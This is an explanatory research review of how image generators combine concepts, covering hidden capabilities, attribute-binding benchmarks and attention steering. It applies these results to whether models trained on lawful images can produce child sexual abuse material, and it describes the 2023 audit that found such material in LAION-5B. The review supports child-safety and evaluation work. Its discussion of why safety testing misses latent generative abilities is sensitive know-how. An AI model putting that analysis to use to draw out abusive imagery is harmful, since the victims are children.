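*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt the assumption, made in most tests of image models, that prompting a model shows everything it can do. Park and colleagues trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, held out small blue ones, and tested copies of the models saved at many points in training.

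At first, models asked for a small blue circle got one property wrong. They produced a small red circle if the two sizes differed more strikingly than the two colours, and a large blue one if the colours differed more. A property's "concept signal", as Park and colleagues call it, is how much the picture changes when that property changes. Models learned properties with a stronger signal sooner. This may be why colour came last in the earlier experiment, even though blue was no rarer than triangles or small objects.

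Later in training, the models shifted away from the near miss quite abruptly. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others still failed. When the researchers steered the same models in other ways, all five produced them from about 6,000 steps. No method worked before then, so it is unlikely that the steering itself gave the models this ability.

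Park and colleagues conclude that the models learned in two stages. The models first became able to vary colour and size separately, and only later learned to use that ability in response to prompts. The second stage could take much longer, and in some runs it never finished.

The team found the same gap in models trained on photographs of celebrities' faces. One model, trained without pictures of women in hats, did not learn to produce them from ordinary prompts in two million training steps, but it did produce them when the team intervened directly on its internal representation. In a similar experiment with smiling instead of hats, the model first produced the wrong combination, then learned to produce the right one from ordinary prompts.

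These models were small, and the researchers had full access to their internals. It is unclear how often such a gap survives in a large commercial model that has finished training. But the result is another reason not to treat failed prompts as evidence of safety, because anyone with the model's parameters can steer it in other ways. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

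### How many combinations a model needs to see

The experiments above hold out one to four combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* describes a larger set of tests, the Visual Generative Lab. The researchers trained small diffusion models from scratch on 64-by-64-pixel pictures, using a program to control the shape, colour, size, position, rotation and number of the objects. They measured each property in the generated pictures with fixed rules, for example by counting the pixels an object covers.

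The main test combines four shapes with eight colours, making 32 combinations. The team trained the model on a random selection that included every shape and every colour at least once, so each held-out combination paired a shape and a colour that the model had seen, but never together. They did the same for other pairs of properties. The table gives the percentage of held-out pictures in which the model got each property right, averaged over six training runs.

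| Properties combined | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape / colour | 93.2 / 94.5 | 98.0 / 95.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour / position | 97.4 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Position / shape | 97.6 / 12.9 | 99.6 / 54.6 | 100 / 100 |
| Colour / number | 79.9 / 38.2 | 96.1 / 37.7 | 99.9 / 97.4 |
| Size / shape | 26.2 / 34.4 | 50.5 / 82.5 | 72.3 / 93.7 |
| Shape / number | 13.3 / 69.6 | 13.7 / 83.7 | 10.0 / 46.4 |

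Higher coverage helped nearly every pair. The table also shows that models can combine a property well with one property and badly with another. At 25% coverage, the models drew the right shape in 93% of unfamiliar pairings with a colour, but in only 13% of unfamiliar pairings with a position. Success on one pair is therefore weak evidence about another, even when they share a property.

The models failed to combine shape and number even at 75% coverage, though they drew their training combinations perfectly. This was partly because the objects stood close together in a row, and in 79% of the generated pictures some of them touched and merged into a blob that matched no shape. The failure may have more to do with spacing than with combining the two concepts.

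Combining size with shape is a deeper difficulty. The label "radius 10" produces a different outline and area for a circle than for a triangle, so the step from "small" to "large" differs between the two shapes, and what the model learns about size from circles does not carry over exactly to triangles. At 75% coverage, most errors were the right shape at the wrong size, and two thirds of the size errors were triangles of one size that came out about 8% too large.

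The models at "25%" had actually seen 11 of the 32 combinations, or 34%, because the team had to add combinations to the random selection to include every shape and colour. The table gives separate scores for shape and colour, so it shows only that both were correct together in between 88% and 93% of those held-out pictures.

A separate experiment fixed the total number of training images, so that the effect of seeing more combinations could be compared with the effect of seeing more images. With 15,000 images spread over 8 of the 32 combinations, both properties were correct in 38% of held-out pictures, though the result varied enormously between training runs. The figure rose to 90% with 16 combinations and 100% with 24, even though the models trained on 24 combinations saw only 625 images of each, compared with 1,875 for those trained on 8. Increasing the total from 5,000 to 15,000 images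 without adding combinations brought no consistent gain.

The team then varied the number of shapes and colours as well. What seemed to matter was how many training combinations each shape appeared in on average:

- With two combinations per shape, accuracy on held-out combinations was about 40%.
- With four, it ranged from 59% to 100%.
- With six or more, it was always 100%.

A network could store a shape that appears in only two colours as two separate things. With six colours, it can more easily learn the shape once and apply any colour to it. But the effect of this measure can't be separated statistically from that of the total number of combinations, which predicts accuracy almost as well, and several of the results come from a single training run. Six is also not a general threshold. In the experiment with eight combinations, the triangle appeared in only one training combination, and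 the diffusion models still learned to draw it in the other three. That task had only two values for each property, which may have made it easier.

### Outside the trained range

A held-out combination consists of values the model saw in training, but a model may also have to produce a value it never saw. Researchers call it interpolation when the new value lies between the training values and extrapolation when it lies beyond them. The models in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* were good at interpolation and mostly poor at extrapolation.

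One group of models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. They drew in-between sizes correctly 97% of the time, but sizes outside the range only 52%. They could draw a radius of 24 pixels, but all of them failed at 27 pixels and above. For position, accuracy fell from 97% between the training positions to 30% a few pixels outside them. Models trained on two to seven objects drew the correct number about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine, and one of the three training runs failed on every number except zero.

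Results for rotation varied widely among ten models that differed only in their random starting point. Four turned an arrow correctly to every angle outside the training range, and three failed badly at the angles farthest from it. All ten were perfect inside the range, so their performance there did not predict which would fail.

Neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not improve extrapolation for any property. A network about 14 times as large did somewhat better on number and position, but not on size or rotation.

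An unfamiliar value for one property can also make a model less accurate on other, familiar properties. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour together, placing the object outside the trained area reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, even though the shapes were familiar. Colour accuracy stayed at 100%. An unfamiliar size did not reduce the accuracy of any other property.

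Better training data can still extend the range in some cases. The model in Bradley's experiments that placed up to seven objects had trained on scenes with one to three. When she trained the same kind of model on one to five objects, it placed ten. When she trained it only on single objects, which gave it no examples of how two objects share a picture, it could not place two.

The distinction between combining and extrapolating matters for age. If a model is trained on lawful pictures of people of all ages, childhood lies within its trained range of ages. But if the network has learned age in sexual images separately from age elsewhere, every age below 18 lies outside the range for sexual images. Whether the model has to combine familiar parts or extrapolate therefore depends on how it represents age internally, which can't be determined from a list of its training data. If a developer removes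 images of children altogether, the model can only extrapolate, unless the filter missed some. The experiments with shapes give some reason to expect that extrapolation is harder, especially to ages far from adulthood, but they offer much less reassurance about ages close to 18.

### Incomplete labels and other design choices

All the models described so far received exact labels for every property. Web captions are vaguer and leave things out, and several experiments suggest that this makes it harder for models to combine concepts.

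Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, but no blue triangles. They then deleted the word "red" from a growing share of the labels for red triangles. With all labels intact, the models drew blue triangles correctly. As the share of incomplete labels grew, the triangles turned purple and eventually red, even though the prompt always included the word "blue". When labels don't mention that the triangles are red, the network may learn redness as part of what "triangle" means.

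Models could sometimes produce a combination even when ordinary prompts failed. With half of those labels incomplete, ordinary prompts failed to produce blue triangles in three of five training runs, but all five models could produce blue triangles when the researchers steered the models differently.

Farid and colleagues measured the effect of language directly. They replaced the exact labels for shape, colour and size with sentences that passed through a ready-made text encoder, and in a further version left some properties out of the training sentences. The diffusion model's accuracy fell as follows:

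| Label in training | Combinations seen in training | Held out, distance 1 | Held out, distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 97.3% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Full sentences | 74.2% | 71.4% | 48.4% |
| Incomplete sentences | 76.6% | 62.5% | 1.6% |

Some of this drop is not specific to new combinations, because with sentences the model also made more mistakes on the combinations it had trained on. With incomplete sentences, the model was about as accurate on the training combinations as with full sentences, but it almost never succeeded at distance 2. A typical error was to draw the nearest training combination, such as a red triangle in place of a blue one.

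The type of generator also matters. Diffusion models predict values that vary continuously. Some other generators divide a picture into patches, represent each patch by an entry from a fixed list, and predict which entry belongs in each patch. Farid and colleagues tested one such model, MaskGIT, on the same shapes. It was right in 85.6% of pictures of its training combinations, 52.4% at distance 1 and 0.7% at distance 2. Changing its learning rate, depth or training length did not help.

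To find the cause, the team changed one part of the design at a time until MaskGIT had become a diffusion model. The biggest improvement came when the model predicted continuous values instead of choosing from a list. The other changes added little by comparison. Other types of generator could therefore also have the ability to combine concepts. Farid and colleagues speculate that continuous predictions help because training a model to choose one correct entry does less to make it represent the properties separately.

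### From shapes to photographs of people

In these experiments, models combine concepts best when the training data include many different pairings, when some pictures differ from each other in only one property, and when the labels mention every property. The lawful training data in question only partly meet these conditions.

Their basic structure favours combination. Ordinary pictures of adults resemble the large red circle in the first experiment, because the other two lawful kinds of picture each differ from them in one way: pictures of children in age, and adult pornography in the kind of content. The excluded combination is then at concept distance 1, where models succeeded first. By this measure it is nearer to the training data than the small blue triangle, which diffusion models learned to draw almost perfectly.

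But concept distance counts only properties chosen in advance, and photographs differ in far more ways than anyone lists. A large and a small red circle differ only in size, whereas a pornographic picture of an adult may also differ from an ordinary one in lighting, framing, setting and caption style. The network must learn which of these differences belong together, a problem that no experiment with shapes poses.

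The missing combinations also follow a different pattern in lawful data. The Visual Generative Lab left out combinations at random, so most shapes appeared with several colours and most colours with several shapes. Lawful data lacks an entire block, because no kind of sexual content appears with any age below 18. A coverage figure such as 75% therefore cannot be carried over from one to the other. Farid and colleagues did leave out whole blocks in a test with 240 combinations of colour, shape and size, and they report that their main findings extend to it. However, those pictures still show a single plain object in a coloured room.

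Age also changes a person's whole appearance, including proportions, skin and face, so it may behave more like size, which the models had trouble transferring from one shape to another, than like colour, which doesn't change a shape's outline. No experiment has yet shown which comparison is better.

The tests on celebrity faces come closest to the real case, and their results are mixed. Okawa and colleagues trained a model on some combinations of gender, smile and hair colour. It learned combinations in roughly the same order as in the tests with shapes, although some never reached full accuracy. It even learned one held-out combination before the training combinations, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to the excess of women in the data. The diffusion model of Farid and colleagues produced a convincing unsmiling blond man without any such picture in its training set. Park's model failed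 with women in hats when given ordinary prompts. Gender affects much of a face, but smiles, hair and hats affect only fairly small areas of it. All these models also trained on faces with clear yes-or-no labels.

Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their observations directly to large modern models. They compare their method to research on mice or fruit flies, which suggests hypotheses about the human brain but cannot by itself justify a medical treatment. Farid and colleagues also see a basic obstacle in web-scale training, where the relevant properties are unknown or entangled.

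The error could go in either direction. A commercial model learns from vague captions and photographs that mix many concepts, which should make combination harder than it is with shapes. But it also sees far more pairings than any of these small models, and the number of distinct pairings was the strongest influence on success in the Visual Generative Lab.

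## Tests of released models: attribute binding and rare combinations

Researchers can also measure how well released models combine concepts, although they seldom know which combinations the training data contained. In most tests, they write hundreds of harmless prompts, such as "a red flower and a yellow vase", generate a few images for each, and count how many images match their prompt.

### Common errors

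Some errors put the right attributes on the wrong objects. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a room with blue curtains and a yellow chair", for which a model might draw yellow curtains and a blue chair. The picture contains every colour and object in the prompt, so it would pass a test that checked only whether they appear together.

An attribute can also leak, meaning it spreads to a neighbouring object or the background. In an example from *Divide & Bind Your Attention for Improved Generative Semantic Nursing* (2023), the picture should show a pink car and a green balloon, but the front of the car is partly green. An automatic scorer can still mark such a picture as correct because part of the car is pink.

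Models sometimes leave out a whole object, which *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) calls catastrophic neglect. In the paper's tests, an open-weight model asked for a yellow bowl and a blue cat sometimes drew only the bowl. A model may also get every object and colour right but put a bench to the right of a car instead of the left, or draw five apples instead of four.

### Where binding breaks down

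Part of the problem comes from the text encoder. Many image models use the encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. Knowing which words a caption contains is usually enough for that task. If a picture shows a yellow bowl and a blue cat, hardly any of the other captions will mention a blue bowl and a yellow cat, so the training does little to teach CLIP which color belongs to which object. Chefer and colleagues note that CLIP often treats a caption as a bag of words, so a picture of a cat alone can match "a cat and a dog" quite well.

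The encoder produces a list of numbers for each word, and each list also carries information from other words in the prompt. Ideally, the list for "cat" includes information from "blue" and none from "yellow". If it includes information from both, the denoising network's input is ambiguous about the cat's color.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) found signs that the encoder matters. It tested five successive versions of an open-weight model that shared one encoder but had trained for different lengths of time. These versions gave two objects their correct colours in only 5% to 10% of images, and longer training brought no lasting gain. The next generation of the model, which had a larger encoder trained on different data, reached 15% to 17%. But the encoder cannot be the whole explanation, because among three other models that shared one encoder, the success rate rose with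 the size of the image network, from 14% to 35%.

The encoded words then reach the picture through cross-attention. The denoising network divides the picture into a grid of patches, and each patch distributes a total weight of 1 over the words of the prompt. A(i, j, n) is the weight that the patch in row i and column j gives to word n. The larger this weight, the more information passes from the word to the patch. If the patches where the bowl is forming give 0.6 to "bowl" and 0.3 to "yellow", the bowl will probably be yellow. If they give the 0.3 to "blue" instead, it will probably be blue.

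This mechanism doesn't force "yellow" to act on the same patches as "bowl". Chefer and colleagues point out that it also doesn't ensure that each word gets a large weight from at least one patch. If no patch gives much weight to "cat", the picture will have no cat.

When the prompt has a weak or confused effect, the model follows patterns from its training data instead. A model that fails to apply the colour requested for a banana will probably draw it yellow. Ghosh and colleagues found that the best model they tested tended to put the first object in the prompt to the left of the second, although the prompts asked for all four directions equally often. Chefer and colleagues saw another such pattern when they asked for subjects that rarely appear together, such as an elephant and a sombrero. The model could draw both, but the results sometimes looked more like paintings than photographs.

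In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) offer a more general explanation. They argue that no current type of image model has a separate internal representation of a rule such as "exactly four objects". Models have to approximate the rule with a smooth mapping from text to pixels, which works much better for overall colour and composition than for exact counts. They do not test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of errors in recent benchmarks.

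### How GenEval and T2I-CompBench score a picture

GenEval consists of 553 short prompts in six tasks: one object, two different objects, two to four objects of the same kind, one coloured object, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours. To score an image, an object detector first finds and outlines the objects in it. The scorer then checks that the right objects are there and, depending on the task, counts them or compares their positions. To check a colour, it cuts the object out, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to find the best match from a list of colours. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt. In 2023, the automatic scores agreed with human judgments on 83% of images, while pairs of human raters agreed with each other on 88%.

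T2I-CompBench++ extends the T2I-CompBench benchmark and has 8,000 prompts in eight categories, including shape, texture and interactions between objects. For attributes, the scorer uses a model that answers questions about pictures. For the prompt "a green bench and a red car", the model gets separate questions about the green bench and the red car, and the scorer multiplies the two probabilities of "yes", so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a score of 0.18. One open-weight model scored 0.72 for colour when the scorer used a single question about the whole prompt, but 0.51 with separate questions.

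The scoring for numbers is more lenient. Half the points are for drawing the right kinds of objects and half for drawing the right number of each. A model that always drew the right objects but never the right number would score 0.5, so the complete models' scores of 0.45 to 0.62 in this category are less impressive than they look.

### Early results

The table shows the percentage of correct images in GenEval's original tests. For comparison, the last row gives the results for real pictures, which Ghosh and colleagues found by searching LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, for the best match to each prompt.

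| Source of the images | One object | Two objects | Counting | One coloured object | Position | Two coloured objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, first generation | 97 | 38 | 35 | 76 | 4 | 6 |
| Same family, second generation | 98 | 51 | 44 | 85 | 7 | 17 |
| Best model tested | 97 | 74 | 66 | 81 | 13 | 35 |
| Search of LAION-5B | 89 | 22 | 37 | 62 | 3 | 0 |

The first-generation model was trained on images from LAION-5B, but it drew pairs of objects and unusual colours more often than the search found them. This suggests that it did not merely reproduce training images. However, the search also used CLIP, which is poor at distinguishing "a blue bowl and a yellow cat" from "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", so a score of 0 doesn't prove that LAION-5B contained no suitable picture.

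Huang and colleagues found faster progress on attributes than on relations. The colour score rose from 0.38 for the oldest model they tested to 0.81 for the best newer one. The score for positions such as "on the left of" rose only from 0.12 to 0.32.

### Benchmarks that fell behind the models

GenEval scores kept rising, but they partly reflected the scorer's mistakes. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of images from eight models. People accepted 93.1% of the images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while the automatic scorer accepted 75.4%. The scorer's object detector had learned from images in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people, so it could fail to recognize a table in a newer model's image. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap between human and automatic judgments "benchmark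 drift". *EPIC* (2026) also reports that, in every GenEval category, a newer AI model accepted some images that the original scorer had rejected.

Kamath and colleagues also tested the models after a language model had expanded each short prompt into a detailed description. By human judgment, the four most recent models then got at least 94.8% of GenEval's prompts right. Those prompts include requests for two objects in two different colours, which the best model of 2023 got right in about a third of its images.

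The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts that combine objects, attributes, numbers and relations mostly at random, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Each prompt has three to ten elements. According to human raters, the best model got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

The second figure is low mainly because the prompts contain many elements, rather than because of a serious failure to combine concepts. If a model gets each element right with probability 0.853, independently of the others, it gets all n elements of a prompt right with probability 0.853ⁿ. This is 62% for three elements and 20% for ten, and the average from three to ten is 38%, close to the 35.8% that the raters found. At the same rate, a model would satisfy a two-element prompt 73% of the time.

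Some elements of a prompt are also much harder than others. One recent model drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly relative to each other only 60% of the time. The four newest models in the study were good at objects and quite good at attributes, but they still had trouble with counting, spatial relations, and actions between two animals, such as one chasing another. Many of their remaining attribute errors occurred when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects, so binding had improved but was still unreliable.

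GenEval 2 may not stay difficult for long. *CAST* (2026) reports that two newer open-weight models already score at least 0.95 on 18.8% and 11.6% of the benchmark's prompts. Other researchers have built harder tests, including GenEval++, which *FiRe* (2026) describes as 280 prompts with richer combinations of attributes, numbers, positions and sizes.

### Results from 2026

Abdoli and colleagues at the company Perle tested four commercial systems in 2026. They took about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs and had a language model select the 48 hardest. The two leading systems scored 84.8 and 82.3 out of 100 and lost points mainly for miscounted objects and distorted shapes. The other two scored 65.7 and 63.3. They garbled written text more often, and one often left out things the prompt asked for.

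The ranking is less certain than these figures suggest, because there were few prompts and AI models did all the grading. Abdoli and colleagues tried to prevent bias by having one model write the criteria and another apply them, but the model that applied them and the top-ranked system were both Gemini models.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) is a much harder test, with 801 prompts with strict requirements that a program can check. The prompts include 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro was the best image model, meeting every requirement in 23.9% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5. Nano Banana Pro's success rate was 17.1% on quantity and precision tasks and 11.2% on spatial reasoning tasks.

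Hu and colleagues chose these prompts because they are difficult, so the scores show the limits of current models but not how often they fail in ordinary use. Nano Banana Pro succeeded in 27.8% of the tasks that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating its defeat. These tasks come closest to testing whether a model can depart from the patterns in its training data, but many describe whole scenes with several parts that a model can get wrong.

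Hu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, a language model, to write a program that draws the picture. It scored 40.5% overall and 40.8% on quantity and precision, although the pictures were less attractive. A program can represent "exactly 23" directly, so the result supports Abdoli and colleagues' explanation for the failures.

In the other test, a language model rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the image model's overall score from 14.9% to 33.0%. Much of the gain came from calculation tasks, where the language model could work out the answer in advance. Rewriting did not improve spatial reasoning, and a second rewriting model made almost no difference overall. Some failures therefore occur because the image model does not work out what the prompt implies, while others persist even with a clearer description.

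### Steering attention while the picture forms

Researchers have also tried to repair binding during sampling, without further training. Attend-and-Excite, by Chefer and colleagues, builds on the observation that an object goes missing when no patch gives enough weight to its word. The method changes the noisy array until each object's word gets strong weight from at least one patch.

At each denoising step, the program runs the network once and reads off the cross-attention weights for each object word. It smooths these weights over neighbouring patches, because a single patch with a high weight may contain only a fragment, such as something shaped like part of an animal. It then finds the highest weight that each word has anywhere in the picture and calculates

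L = maxₙ [1 − maxᵢⱼ A(i, j, n)]

The inner maximum finds the patch where word n has the most influence, and the outer one picks out the most neglected word. If "bowl" reaches a weight of 0.7 somewhere but "cat" never exceeds 0.2, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.8, so L is 0.8 and the cat needs help. The program shifts the noisy array x slightly in the direction that reduces L:

x′ = x − α · ∇L

Here α sets the size of the shift, and ∇L is the gradient of L. The network then denoises x′ as usual. At the next step, a different word may be the most neglected.

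The program makes these corrections only in the first half of the process, because later steps no longer move objects around. At a few steps, it repeats the correction until every object word reaches a minimum weight. It raises this minimum gradually, because too many changes at once can push the array outside what the network has learned to handle and make the picture incoherent.

Chefer and colleagues asked 65 people which of four methods best matched each prompt. For pairs of animals, 90.7% of the answers favoured Attend-and-Excite and 2.3% favoured the unmodified model. For an animal with an object, or two objects, about 77% favoured Attend-and-Excite. The method acts only on the words for objects, but it also made the objects' colours more accurate. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which has already passed some information from "blue" to "cat", so strengthening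 "cat" also helps make the cat blue.

In tests by Huang and colleagues, the method raised one model's colour score from 0.51 to 0.64 but its position score only from 0.13 to 0.15. Liu and colleagues' composable diffusion method, which adds together a separate denoising prediction for each concept, lowered the colour score to 0.41 because it often blends the objects. *CoBind* (2026) describes another method that needs no training and varies its corrections between denoising stages.

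Attend-and-Excite does not change the model's parameters, so when it turns a failure into a success, the model must already have been able to draw the missing object, much like the small models of Park and colleagues. A benchmark score can therefore underestimate what a released model can draw.

### How often concepts appear in training data

Prompts with familiar objects are easier, and several studies have tried to measure by how much. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares how often a concept appears in training data with how well models recognize it. Performance rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency:

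accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f

Here f is the number of training examples of the concept, and a and b are constants. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds five percentage points, gaining another five requires a total of 10,000 examples. The formula does not work for a frequency of zero, because zero has no logarithm. The study therefore looks at absent concepts separately and finds that models do markedly worse on them.

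These results are about recognizing single concepts in pictures. They don't show what happens when each concept is common in the training data but the pair is absent. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images with combinations of objects that never occurred in its training data. They could accurately predict its performance from how often each object occurred individually. They conclude that CLIP learns to represent objects separately and can readily recombine them.

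This is consistent with the finding that CLIP treats captions as bags of words. To recognize an unfamiliar pair such as a piano and a penguin, CLIP only has to detect both objects, not determine which one is black. It can therefore represent objects separately and still bind attributes to them poorly.

The study by Wiedemer and colleagues is among the best evidence from real data that how often concepts appear in the training data can matter more than whether they appear together. If the same held for image generation, a model could draw a combination missing from its training data as long as both concepts were common there. However, CLIP recognizes images rather than generating them, and two objects side by side are easier to represent separately than two properties of one person.

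*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) defines the imitation threshold as the smallest number of training images of a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, that an image generator needs to produce recognizable imitations. In principle, one could find the threshold by training the same model with 1, 2, 3 and more such images until the imitations became recognizable. The study instead counts the training images that show a concept and scores how closely the model's pictures resemble it. Its examples include celebrities with as few as 3 training images and as many as 90,000.

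Retraining a large model for every possible count would be far too expensive. Comparing different people within one model avoids this, but it works only if their faces are about equally easy to learn. In the experiments of Okawa and colleagues, even shape and colour had clearly different thresholds.

An imitation threshold also applies to a single concept, so it does not measure how many examples of a combination a model needs. That number may be zero if the model can already combine the parts.

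### The difficulty of proving that a combination is new

Wiedemer and colleagues had to search training data to establish which combinations were absent. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial image models because the companies keep the data secret. Even public collections are too large to check by hand, and their captions leave out much of what the images show.

The word "unseen" in a benchmark can therefore be misleading. Huang and colleagues divide some of their prompts into seen and unseen combinations, and a model they fine-tuned did slightly worse on the unseen ones. But the unseen combinations are missing only from the benchmark's training prompts, which Huang and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The original model may have encountered many of these combinations in its web data.

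Kamath and colleagues note that developers train newer models on growing amounts of synthetic data as well as natural images. A metal flamingo may be almost impossible to photograph, but an earlier image model can generate thousands of pictures of one. If those pictures enter a newer model's training set, the model may have trained on a combination that looks new to a person. Success on strange prompts shows that a model is flexible, but it usually doesn't show that the model has combined concepts it never saw together.

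### Why binding errors are not evidence of safety

A model that mixes up the colours of a bowl and a cat may still be able to combine lawful images of children with adult pornography to produce CSAM. Most binding errors arise when a prompt contains several objects and the model assigns an attribute to the wrong one. Age and sexual content can both be properties of the same person, so there need not be a second object that could wrongly receive either attribute.

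GenEval shows how much this competition matters. The second-generation model in the table drew a single object in the right colour 85% of the time, and when asked for two objects, it drew both 51% of the time. If colouring each of two objects had been as easy as colouring one alone, the model would have got about 38% of images with two coloured objects right. It got 17% right, so having to match colours to objects cut the success rate by more than half.

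Counting and positioning errors are even less relevant, because drawing five apples instead of four doesn't show whether a model can combine two properties in one apple. These errors dominate the newest benchmarks, so a low score on GenOlympiad is no reason to feel reassured about child safety.

Even real binding errors offer little protection when a user can try again. At a success rate of 17%, four attempts would produce at least one correct image 53% of the time. Swapped attributes can also create a combination that nobody requested, as when a prompt for blue curtains and a yellow chair produces a blue chair.

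However, success with single objects does not prove the opposite. A model can draw a red car without separating redness from cars, because red cars are familiar. A model that has learned a similar link between sexual content and adults may fail by drawing the familiar combination, without misplacing any attribute. Binding benchmarks barely measure this failure, because they mostly test whether a model can keep several objects apart.

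GenEval 2 gives objects random materials and colours, and the newest models usually draw them correctly. In an example from Abdoli and colleagues, two of the four systems drew a mailbox in the shape of a car, as prompted, and the other two drew an ordinary mailbox with wheels. These results suggest that current models can often give a single object an unusual property, but none of these benchmarks verifies that the combination was missing from the training data.

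## What audits of training data and case reports show

A real model can be used to test whether lawful ingredients are enough only if its training data is known to contain no CSAM. Nobody had checked this for LAION-5B, the public collection of web images behind several widely used models, until December 2023, when David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. His audit found more than 3,000 suspected abusive images. This undermined the main real-world evidence for the composition claim but did not show that the claim was wrong.

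### What researchers believed before the audit

Six months earlier, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) had reported that people were using openly shared image models to produce CSAM. The usual explanation was composition. According to TRT World, anti-abuse researchers thought unchecked models produced such images only by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and harmless photos of children. The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset* attributes the same belief to the Stanford researchers.

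This explanation was inferred from three facts: models were producing the images, their training data contained both kinds of lawful material, and nobody had documented any CSAM in it. The inference fails if the data did contain CSAM, and there were early hints that it did. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the leaders of LAION, the nonprofit that assembled the dataset, knew of the possibility as early as 2021.

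In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel said that people who worked with the dataset had mentioned inappropriate images and captions, but nobody had measured the problem. Thiel said one reason was that people are not legally allowed to search for CSAM, and anyone who had come across it would have had to report it.

### How the audit worked

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.85 billion links to images, taken from a public index of the web (LAION, 2023). Each entry has the image's address, a caption, and a few automatic estimates, such as how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. The dataset doesn't contain the images themselves, so anyone training a model on it has to download them from the original websites.

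Thiel could therefore examine the dataset without handling the images. He began with entries that were especially likely to be abusive, based partly on the dataset's own estimates, and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each picture, reduces it to a perceptual fingerprint (a code that changes little if the picture is resized), and compares the fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view such material, checked the matches where possible. The researchers viewed none of it, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

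Researchers then looked for entries similar to the matches. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one part of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA recognized 88 of those, but only 43 were different images, some appearing up to eight times.

PhotoDNA recognizes only images already catalogued. To find others, the team used a classifier from Thorn that estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States, contributed exact fingerprints of known images. An exact fingerprint stops matching if the image file changes at all, but the dataset already listed such fingerprints for its pictures, so this method could find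 images that were no longer online.

Altogether, the audit found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reports.

### How many abusive images there were

The audit's count is a lower bound, mainly because about 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead. The images they pointed to may still have been online when developers downloaded their training data. If links to CSAM go dead at the same rate as other links, the audit could examine about 70% of the abusive images, and the true number is about 1.4 times the number found (1/0.7).

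Thiel expects CSAM to disappear faster than other material. If half of the links to it were dead, the actual number would be twice the number found, and if four fifths were dead, it would be five times that number. He told Hendrix that his own estimate, a gut feeling, is two to five times the number found. He also stressed that much of the material is ambiguous because the dataset contains many intimate pictures of people whose age nobody can determine.

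LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the audit's official publication date, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) says it compared the entries with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. It also used fingerprints from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside experts had confirmed.

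LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links that might still lead to illegal images known to its partner organizations, since many of the links are probably dead. This is compatible with Thiel's lower bound because the two estimates measure different things. A dead link still matters for what a model learned if it worked when the developer downloaded the picture.

LAION's search also missed any image that its partners had not catalogued, and because it relied on exact fingerprints, it could miss altered copies of catalogued images. The 3,114 fingerprints that Thiel supplied produced only 1,714 matches, and LAION does not explain the difference. LAION concludes that the number of suspected links is on the order of one or two thousand "and not larger". That conclusion is reasonable for catalogued images, but the search cannot establish it for all abusive images in the dataset.

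Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that if LAION removed only the abusive entries, anyone could compare the old and cleaned versions to get a list of links to CSAM. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries too. It published two cleaned versions, one of which also leaves out most sexual images.

The new dataset did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre said, in comments TRT World published, that many people had one such model on their own computers and that nobody could take it back.

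### Why the audit left the composition claim untested

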